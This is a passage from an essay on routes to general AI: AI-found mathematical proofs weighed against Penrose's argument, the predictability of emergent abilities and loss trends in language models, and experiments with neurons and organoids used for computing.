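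The proof also shows that Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent, which nobody could vouch for when Koellner used that system as an example. Mathematicians learned this from a proof found with a machine, not by the kind of direct insight that Lucas's argument needs.

A defender of Penrose could reply that the insight came from Alpöge. Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge's guidance over several months was critical. This is a fair objection to using the Riemann proof by itself, but it doesn't apply to the unit distance result, where the only human contribution was typing in the question.

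Aaronson points out that the unit distance problem was in some ways well suited to a machine. Mathematicians had spent most of their time trying to prove Erdős right, and the counterexample needed algebraic number theory, which few people who study such problems know. OpenAI had also presumably tried hundreds of problems that the model didn't solve. These are good reasons not to infer a high success rate. But a single clear success, even after many failures, is enough to cast doubt on the claim that a program can't have original mathematical ideas at all.

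Penrose can still consistently hold that people have an uncomputable ingredient and that research mathematics rarely needs it. But he would then lose much of the reason for believing in the ingredient, because the achievements of mathematicians were supposed to be the evidence for it.

### Whether some problems are inherently hard for machines

The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo had given a more general reason to expect machines to struggle. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, written before these results, argue roughly as follows:

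1. A central goal of mathematics is to find proofs, which amounts to deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms.
2. In general this is extremely hard. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do it for every statement. Even for arithmetic with addition alone, where an algorithm exists, some short statements would take impossibly long to decide.
3. So settling significant open questions will remain inherently difficult, whatever advances there are in AI.

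They also observed that nearly all of machines' successes until then concerned statements of the form "there is a number with a certain property", where the property is easy to check. If such a statement is true, a machine can confirm it by trying one number after another. Most famous open problems are instead about whether every number has some property, or about something more complicated, and no amount of trying cases will prove them. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant question of this harder kind, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that a machine had settled.

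The Jacobian counterexample fits their pattern, since anyone can check it by algebra. The unit distance result doesn't, because Erdős's conjecture was about growth as the number of points increases without limit, so no single set of points could have refuted it. The Riemann proof is the kind of case they had not seen.

Dean and Naibo did allow that a machine might one day prove a great theorem by something close to brute force, since "this theorem has a proof" is itself a claim that something easily checked exists. By brute force they mean a search that the mathematical content of the problem doesn't guide. Although the 17 million lines could suggest such a search, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early analysis, the proof appears to use the full power of modern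 work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Dean and Naibo give the Langlands program and algebraic geometry as examples of conceptual, "fashionable" mathematics, which they contrast with the subjects where automation had succeeded.

They said their argument would become obsolete if enough successes showed that the available methods can handle the cases people care about. That now looks fairly close to the truth. The theorems behind step 2 still hold, but they concern all possible statements, and mathematicians ask about a small and unusual selection. Guerzhoy found much the same gap in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning.

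The theorems also wouldn't give people any advantage over machines. If human mathematicians are computable, the same limits apply to them. Anyone who argues that what is hard for machines is easier for minds has already assumed that minds do something uncomputable.

### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede dispute that AI is solving these problems at all. They first argued this after OpenAI announced in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to get both together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first seeing why the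 theorem was true. AI can produce a logical proof that is not intelligible, which De Toffoli and Duede call an answer but not yet a solution.

After November they applied this to the Riemann proof. In De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they explain that a proof has a special value because a reader can, in principle, go through it without having to trust anyone. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, which he later called a joke.)

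They are right about what mathematicians want, and other results have the same problem. In October OpenAI released more than 370 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her in his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as saying that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

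Even a readable paper may not explain the proof that a machine has checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof.

But intelligibility in this sense depends on the reader, whereas Penrose's claim is about what it takes to find and judge a proof. People's inability to follow an argument is very weak evidence about how a system produced it, since an expert's proof can be just as opaque to a beginner.

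Some of the AI proofs are also intelligible. In spring 2026 an amateur mathematician, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that people had tried and failed to solve for 60 years, and it produced a correct proof less than a page long. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes Jared Lichtman of Stanford calling it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. The model did not use Erdős's probabilistic framing, which human mathematicians had always started from.

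People have begun to work through the Riemann proof too. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though it relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove outright. The number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to a packed theatre in Cambridge on 1 December, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. If they find that the ideas are new and useful elsewhere, it will be hard to argue that the machine produced only an answer.

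### New questions and new axioms

De Toffoli and Duede also say that mathematics is much more than solving problems. Mathematicians develop concepts and theories and decide which questions are worth asking. In May François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at AxiomMath, told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

A colleague of the mathematician Olle Häggström took this further after the Riemann proof, saying that no AI has come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis because AI is incapable of genuine creativity. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, answers that goalpost-moving has never been so "intense and frantic". His more substantial reply is that a question becomes famous through years of attention from other mathematicians, and the best models have been capable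 of independent research for less than a year. No AI could therefore have passed this test yet, however creative it was.

Anyone who used to say that machines would never solve such problems can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. The accusation is less fair to De Toffoli and Duede, whose view of what proofs are for is much older than these results. Some early evidence also counts against a strict division between solving problems and inventing concepts. Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Mathematicians usually judge a new concept by whether other people find a use for it, and we don't yet know whether they will for this code.

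Choosing new axioms is closer to Penrose's own argument. ejhong's *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"* reports asking several AI models what Penrose might still say is beyond computation. One suggested that his claim was about the capacity to keep seeing that the current system is missing something true, and to extend it, rather than about any particular insight, which always looks mechanical once someone has written it down. This seems a reasonable defence of Penrose, though it isn't his own statement. The 2026 proofs checked in Lean don't bear on it, because they all stay within a system that people chose.

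As Lucas's critics pointed out, a program can easily keep adding axioms, but it is harder to have a good reason to believe them. The continuum hypothesis would be a much better test. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, and set theorists have argued for decades about which further axioms to accept. If a machine proposed an axiom that settled the question, and gave reasons for it that most set theorists found convincing, Penrose's defenders would lose their best remaining example of something only people do. This would not refute his formal claim, because the enlarged system would still have its own Gödel sentence.

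People may not justify axioms by a special kind of insight either. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof, but that guarantee assumes set theory. By Gödel's second theorem, any such guarantee must assume something from outside Lean's own logic. Mathematicians trust set theory partly because a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction, and a program could weigh that kind of evidence too.

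The result that would help Penrose most is a class of problems that people solve and machines don't. The problems would have to be precise enough for Lean to check the answers, and the machines would need access to the same literature as the people. The gap would also have to persist over several generations of models, even as they improved at everything else. In May, Thomas Bloom, who tracks solutions to Erdős problems, told Physics World that as far as he knew AI hadn't done anything interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. If that were still true in ten years, it would be worth taking seriously. P versus NP wouldn't qualify at present, because people haven't solved it either.

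Even a lasting gap could have an ordinary cause, such as a shortage of written examples to learn from. Penrose's supporters would need to show that the gap remained when the machines had plenty of examples and computing power.

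## Whether new abilities in trained models can be predicted

Ordinary training produced the mathematical abilities that AI models showed in 2026, and very few people foresaw them. General intelligence might also arrive in a routine training run that nobody expected to produce it. If so, an unpredictable route to it already exists, in the sense that the process is computable but its results are hard to foresee. This route doesn't need new physics, living tissue or an open-ended evolutionary search.

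### Weak and strong emergence

Researchers often call such abilities emergent, a word that covers two different claims. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it is surprising but still follows from the parts and their rules. An example is the glider in the Game of Life, a small pattern that crawls across the grid. Gliders aren't written into the rules, but anyone who applies the rules to the right arrangement of five live cells will see one. A property is strongly emergent if even someone who knew everything about the parts and could calculate without limit could not deduce it. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent.

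The AI debate is about weak emergence. A trained network and the program that trains it are both algorithms, so someone who recorded the program, the data and the random choices made during training could repeat the run exactly and get a model with the same abilities.

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network's abilities are properties of the whole network, and that nobody can derive them analytically from what its neurons do. Part of his evidence is that training is sensitive to tiny changes. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single starting weight by about 10^-10 can affect the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights. Computers also round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so two runs of the same program can diverge.

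But Havlík accepts that a network with fixed weights is deterministic, and he compares this sensitivity to chaos in the weather. Chaos doesn't make a process uncomputable, and a programmer can remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of the calculations. Training may well be computationally irreducible, but that would only mean that forecasters can't work out the result in fewer steps than the training itself takes.

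The sensitivity may also matter less for abilities than for individual weights. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen compared five runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The models often became suddenly better or worse at predicting particular tokens, and these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run.

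### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that large models have but small models lack, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. On many tests, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

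Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten tokens, each independently right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, the model succeeds with probability p^10. For a 100-token answer, that probability is p^100.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Chance that all 100 are right |
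|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | about 10^-30 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | about 2 × 10^-10 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A steady rise in p therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success, and longer answers make the success look more sudden.

The addition results fit this explanation quite well. If every sum had a four-digit answer and errors on each digit were independent, the three scores would correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. Model size roughly doubles from the first score to the second, and doubles almost four times from the second to the third. Accuracy on individual digits rose more slowly per doubling in the second step, even though the score seems to leap there.

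Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published jumps in ability using scores that give partial credit. They got mostly smooth curves but accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how generally this approach works. Another explanation for the jumps is that larger models are better at using examples in the prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. Gradual improvement in one or both of these skills could then explain many seemingly separate abilities.

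The scoring argument is more useful for explaining past jumps than for predicting new ones. To predict a jump, a forecaster has to pick the task in advance, know roughly how many steps it takes, and assume that p, the chance of getting each token right, will keep rising as before. When p is 0.5, a test of 100 questions will probably show no perfect ten-token answers, so the forecaster has to measure p directly.

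All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, because one wrong line can stop a program from running and one false step makes a proof invalid. Models can sometimes find and fix their own mistakes, and then they do better on long tasks than the last column suggests, but that ability would also have to be forecast.

### Changes inside the network

For Krakauer and colleagues, a jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They want evidence of a new internal organisation that allows a shorter description of the system and still predicts what it will do. Engineers, for example, can describe flowing water by its pressure and speed without following each molecule. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

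- The new organisation appears as the system grows.
- It appears rapidly at some critical point.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It finds new basic units for encoding patterns.
- What it learns on one task helps with others.

They think most claims about language models don't meet this standard, because researchers report only what the models can do. A language model learns a lot of structure from its training text, so impressive behaviour doesn't by itself show that it has a new internal mechanism. They find an unpublished experiment by Guth and Ménard more persuasive, in which a statistical pattern in a network's weights changed from one type to another just where the network's error on test data peaked.

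Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict, almost the opposite of what Wei and colleagues meant by the word. If researchers could find the few internal quantities that matter for an ability, they could track those quantities for signs that the ability was about to appear.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". In September 2025, they thought language models had emergent capabilities at most, just as calculators have superhuman arithmetic without being intelligent. GPT-5.4 Pro's later one-page proof of a 60-year-old Erdős problem is some evidence against their view, because it achieved a lot with a short argument.

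Physicists call an abrupt change like the boiling of water a phase transition. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for one in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, which they trained on a small Shakespeare collection one character at a time. They tracked the average length of the words it produced, how many were correct, and how varied they were. Early in training, the output changed from random fragments to coherent words at a distinct point, which didn't show up in the usual curves of prediction error.

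They argue that a scoring artefact can't explain several measures changing together, but this is only partly convincing. A five-letter word counts as correct only if all five letters are correct, so counting correct words is all-or-nothing scoring again, and the other measures come from the same text. The experiment does show that average error can hide a change obvious to anyone reading the output.

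Grokking is a clearer case. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks first memorised the training examples while still guessing on new ones. Much later, they quite suddenly began getting new ones right. Hong and Hong describe later work that found that the circuits for the general rule formed gradually while the score on new examples stayed flat. Researchers who knew what to look for could therefore anticipate the change. But they already understood clock arithmetic, and nobody has a comparable description of what general intelligence would look like inside a network.

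An abrupt change can also be predictable if people have observed it before. Water boils suddenly, but at a known temperature. Someone who repeated the Shakespeare experiment would know roughly when to expect words. The largest training runs are harder to forecast because nobody has done one of that size before.

### Loss, scores and abilities

People who say they can predict AI progress may mean they can predict a model's average loss, its score on a particular task, or which new abilities it will have. Someone who can predict one of these may not be able to predict the others.

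Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability p_i that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i,

where N is the number of tokens. This is also called log-perplexity. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

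OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks loss is the best guide to the overall pace of AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many methods used in AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a good predictor on a very large body of data. The post gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The main figures below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with each loss also converted into a typical probability for the correct token.

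| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet reached |

A rise from 40% to 47% doesn't suggest that a model will start to do original mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on this scale. The last row of the table forecasts that something important will happen but doesn't specify what.

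A model can also be highly capable despite having a very high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows.

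In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' progress isn't reflected in their loss. He compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a forecaster who predicted loss perfectly would still miss about half the progress in scores.

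Tests on small models can also mislead, because some training methods help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A method might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations), but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that tried it only at the smaller size would probably think it hardly worth using.

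### The 2026 break in the loss trend

The trend in loss has broken too, although loss ought to be the easiest of these things to forecast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from GPT-4 to the model with the mathematical results was 0.15, which would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

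Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the factor as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies used different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have made the trend before 2026 look too flat. The token change wouldn't explain why loss fell so quickly among the later models.

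In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. For about two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied all that work using computing power it already had. This seems plausible, since loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Even so, an outsider who knew that a catch-up was possible could not have predicted its timing or size from that alone.

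Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, that predict loss from the computation and data used with a given method. They don't predict when a company will build a bigger model or find a better method, so the break doesn't show that they failed. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against computation instead of dates, which would help separate the effect of a bigger model from that of a better method.

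Capability scores have also begun to rise faster at different times for different companies. In a LessWrong comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's change came later because it got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later, though many people attribute it to AI agents helping with research.

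How fast models improve also depends on the kind of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time of the first reasoning models. The fourth allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and gave them no outside tools. Developers hadn't focused on training models for those conditions, which may explain why progress there didn't speed up.

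OpenAI's test scores began improving faster in 2024 with little change in loss. In 2026 its loss began falling faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching acceleration. Anyone tracking only one of these measures would therefore have missed a change in the other. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers tentatively explain the mismatch by noting that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that improvements in this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

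### How much warning there would be

Safety assessments already depend on such trends continuing. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it projected six months ahead how long a task models could complete, and judged from this that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It warned that it couldn't rule out a significant break, such as from a better algorithm or a large increase in computing power. OpenAI's loss trend broke about three months later. This shows that the warning was reasonable, but not that METR's assessment was wrong, because the capability indices stayed on trend.

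General intelligence would probably give more warning than a single ability. It consists of many abilities, and if each has its own threshold, a model will cross some well before others. Enough sudden jumps at different points add up to a fairly gradual rise. There would be less warning if many abilities depended on one missing ingredient. The arrival of reasoning models is a mild example, because scores on several measures began to rise faster together.

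Developers can get earlier warning of new abilities by testing partly trained models, giving credit for partial success, and testing again after reinforcement learning or the addition of new tools. These tests can only find abilities that someone thought to test for. They work best when p is rising steadily, which a new training method may change.

A company can also build up progress without using it. Larsen and colleagues warn that if researchers kept discovering better methods under a limit on loss, someone could later apply those methods all at once, and models would improve quickly. According to gw, something similar happened at OpenAI by accident.

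Much of the evidence that would give warning is private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, nine months after the trend broke. Until then, outsiders could use the new models but couldn't see that pretraining had sped up.

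## What would have to exist before each route could work

Ordinary training already produces very capable models, even though nobody can predict exactly what the next one will do. People might also reach general intelligence by harnessing an uncomputable physical process, growing a mind from living tissue, or running an undirected search until it finds one, but each of these routes needs several advances that haven't been made yet. Most of those advances have to come in order, so outsiders can judge a route's progress by its earliest missing step.

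### Uncomputable physics

To build a mind on physics that no Turing machine can simulate, people would need:

1. A theory that predicts an uncomputable process and explains how to test for it. This step is incomplete.
2. A laboratory demonstration of the process. Nobody has one.
3. Enough control over the process to give it a chosen question and read off the answer. Nobody has this.
4. A way to use the answers for thinking. Nobody has this either.

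Penrose and Hameroff's Orch OR proposal is an attempt at the first step, but it still has no law for what determines the outcome of a collapse.

Controlling an uncomputable process might be harder than demonstrating that one exists. Physicists understand radioactive decay very well, but they can't make a particular atom decay at a time they choose. An uncomputable process could also be well confirmed but useless, because its outputs didn't help with any problem people wanted to solve.

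If engineers had a device that solved the halting problem, they would still have to build the rest of the mind around it, probably from ordinary AI. The device could settle Goldbach's conjecture by determining whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops, but by itself it couldn't recognise a face or plan a journey.

If brains already use a non-algorithmic or unpredictable process, people who grow brain tissue might get its benefits without a theory of how it works, much as farmers bred animals long before anyone understood genes. This route would then depend on progress with living tissue.

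### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers have done many more experiments with living tissue. The steps here are roughly:

1. Keep human neurons alive on a chip and exchange signals with them. Laboratories can do this for months.
2. Use feedback to change what the neurons do. This works for very simple tasks.
3. Grow much more tissue, with a blood supply and something like a brain's structure. Nobody can do this yet.
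4. Keep it alive for years. The usual limit is somewhere between a few months and a little over a year.
5. Get rich information in and out. Researchers can do this only crudely.
6. Get similar results from one piece of tissue to the next. This is still a serious problem.
7. Train the tissue reliably on any task someone chooses. Nobody can do this.

The best-known experiment is DishBrain. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported, in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, that neurons in a dish had apparently learned to play a version of the arcade game Pong. They grew human or rodent neurons in a flat layer on a chip covered with electrodes. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) gives a figure of about 800,000 neurons, while *Playing Brains*, a discussion of the ethics, gives about a million cells per chip.

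Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, describe how the game worked:

1. The ball's height determined which of eight electrodes sent pulses to the neurons. Its horizontal position determined how fast the pulses came, from 4 to 40 a second.
2. A computer counted electrical spikes from the neurons in certain areas of the chip. More activity in one pair of areas moved the paddle one way, and more in another pair moved it the other way.
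3. If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave the same short burst of pulses.
4. If it missed, the electrodes gave random pulses for four seconds, and a four-second rest followed.

Neurons in a dish presumably have no built-in reason to play Pong, so the experiment relied on the free energy principle, a theory that nervous systems change in ways that make their input more predictable. Hitting the ball prevented random pulses. Kagan and colleagues saw apparent learning within five minutes, but not under control conditions, and found that the feedback was important.

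Khajehnejad and colleagues then compared 24 cultures with three standard deep reinforcement learning programs. A culture got through about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so they gave each program 70 rallies too, and repeated this from 150 random starting points. The cultures had longer rallies on average, even compared with programs that received as little information about the ball as the neurons did. Only the cultures' rallies became significantly longer during the session.

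All three programs overtook the cultures after playing tens of thousands of rallies, so the neurons' advantage was in learning from very little experience. A culture would need about two days of continuous play to complete even 10,000 rallies, whereas a simulated game can run much faster.

It's doubtful how far this applies to computers in general. The programs started from random numbers, while neurons have learning mechanisms that evolution has refined. A current AI agent could write code that keeps the paddle level with the ball without first playing a rally. Some of the researchers also work for Cortical Labs, the Australian company that developed DishBrain and now sells a successor.

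### Organoids that hear vowels and read Braille

A brain organoid is a small piece of tissue, grown from stem cells, that resembles part of a brain. Unlike DishBrain's flat layer, it is three-dimensional. In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues used organoids in Brainoware, a system based on a method called reservoir computing. They turned recorded sounds, or a changing series of numbers, into electrical pulses. The organoid responded with a complicated pattern of activity, which an ordinary program learned to interpret.

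Brainoware got steadily better at telling Japanese vowels apart and at predicting a chaotic series. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) reports that on the prediction task it needed four rounds of training to do about as well as a neural network designed for sequences, which needed 50 rounds to do better than the organoid. As with Pong, the tissue learned faster but the program eventually performed better. Because the interpreting program also learns, it can be hard to tell how much of the improvement in such systems comes from the tissue.

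The Braille experiment in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) shows this problem more clearly. The researchers slid a touch sensor over the 26 Braille letters 1,300 times. They divided each recording into eight regions, one for each electrode on an organoid, and converted the strength and timing of the touch into pulses. They then counted the organoid's spikes at each electrode for half a second, and a standard classification program guessed the letter from the eight counts.

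With one organoid, the program was right about 61% of the time on average, and with the combined responses of three, it was right 83% of the time. Random guessing would be right 3.85% of the time. According to the journal's notice, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), scientists aren't sure why three did so much better than one. Liu and colleagues suggest that each organoid responds a little differently to the same letter, so combining their responses gives the program more information.

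But the same program scored 82% when Liu and colleagues gave it the pulses directly, without any organoid. So one organoid lost much of the information, and three together roughly preserved it. None of this tested learning, because the organoids received no feedback about their answers.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still helped by making the system more resistant to errors. When the researchers corrupted half the channels in four ways, the three-organoid system scored 68% to 83%, while the program working directly from the pulses scored 55% to 67%. However, they corrupted the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so no organoid received a damaged signal. The three organoids also gave the program three sets of readings for each letter, and ordinary software can keep extra copies too.

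### The CL1 and HIVE

DishBrain's successor is the CL1, a box containing living neurons, a chip and the equipment that keeps the cells alive. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the first commercially available system of its kind. The companies and researchers involved mostly hope for computing that uses less power, and don't claim to be building a general intelligence.

The most careful test of the CL1 so far shows how much work it takes to teach neurons something easy. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. Each culture received a single signal indicating whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or elsewhere (to the right or behind). The agent then moved forward, turned left or turned right, depending on which of three areas of the chip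 was most active. The researchers followed good moves with regular bursts of pulses and other moves with random ones.

The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and length of the pulses, over about 4,000 hours. Twelve combinations consistently led to learning. With the best settings, cultures scored 18% to 25% higher than a standard learning program called a deep Q-network (DQN), which had the same number of moves to learn from.

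The controls are good evidence that the neurons themselves were learning. The improvement disappeared when the researchers scrambled which area controlled which move, and when they used a dish without neurons. The best settings also worked on other cultures in later sessions. With the worst settings, the neurons seemed to change in a way that made their moves fit the signal less and less.

The lead over the DQN is less impressive, because each had only 150 moves, which is very few for a DQN. A three-line rule would do well at this task: go forward if the smell is ahead, turn left if it is to the left, and otherwise turn right. Zhou and colleagues left such rules out because they wanted to compare systems that learn. That is fair, but the result therefore doesn't show that neurons are the best way to solve the problem. Most of the researchers work for Cortical Labs.

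*Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company unveiled HIVE, which links 15 CL1 units. On a similar navigation task, a DQN got about 32% of the maximum score and the best single unit got 40%. Several units deciding together got about 70%, and groups of specialised units got about 80%. Joining seven units also raised accuracy at recognising symbols from about 80% to 99%. These scores come from the company, and *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) calls them preliminary.

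Simple voting might explain much of this. If seven units were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Voting would be even more accurate with several symbols to choose from, because the wrong votes would be split among them. Edwards reports that the units began to specialise without anyone teaching them to, but also that the researchers divided the work between specialist groups to get the best navigation score. A detailed paper would need to separate these effects before anyone could conclude that the linked cultures form something like a larger brain.

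### What the tissue still lacks

All of these systems are tiny compared with a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Reports differ on how many neurons a CL1 unit has. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000, while Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) implies about 800,000. The organoid figure below comes from 张's Chinese news report *三个人脑类器官协同“读懂”盲文字母* (2026).

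| System | Neurons | Copies needed to match a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| One Braille organoid | About 10,000 | 8.6 million |
| DishBrain | About 800,000 | About 108,000 |
| HIVE (15 CL1 units) | 3 to 12 million | About 7,000 to 29,000 |

Organoids stay small partly because they have no blood supply, so oxygen has to soak in from the outside. Talavera and Ulmann explain that this stunts the tissue and eventually kills it. HIVE suggests linking many small cultures instead. But separate cultures can communicate only through their electrodes, whereas a brain's neurons have about 10^14 connections with one another.

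More neurons alone wouldn't be enough. The worm *C. elegans* finds food by smell with only 302 neurons, while Zhou and colleagues had to search through more than a thousand settings to get far larger cultures to do something similar. The worm's neurons have an inherited wiring plan and a body. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a brain's architecture and of structured sensory input among the main limits of flat cultures. So people may have to reproduce much of a brain's development, and perhaps something like a childhood.

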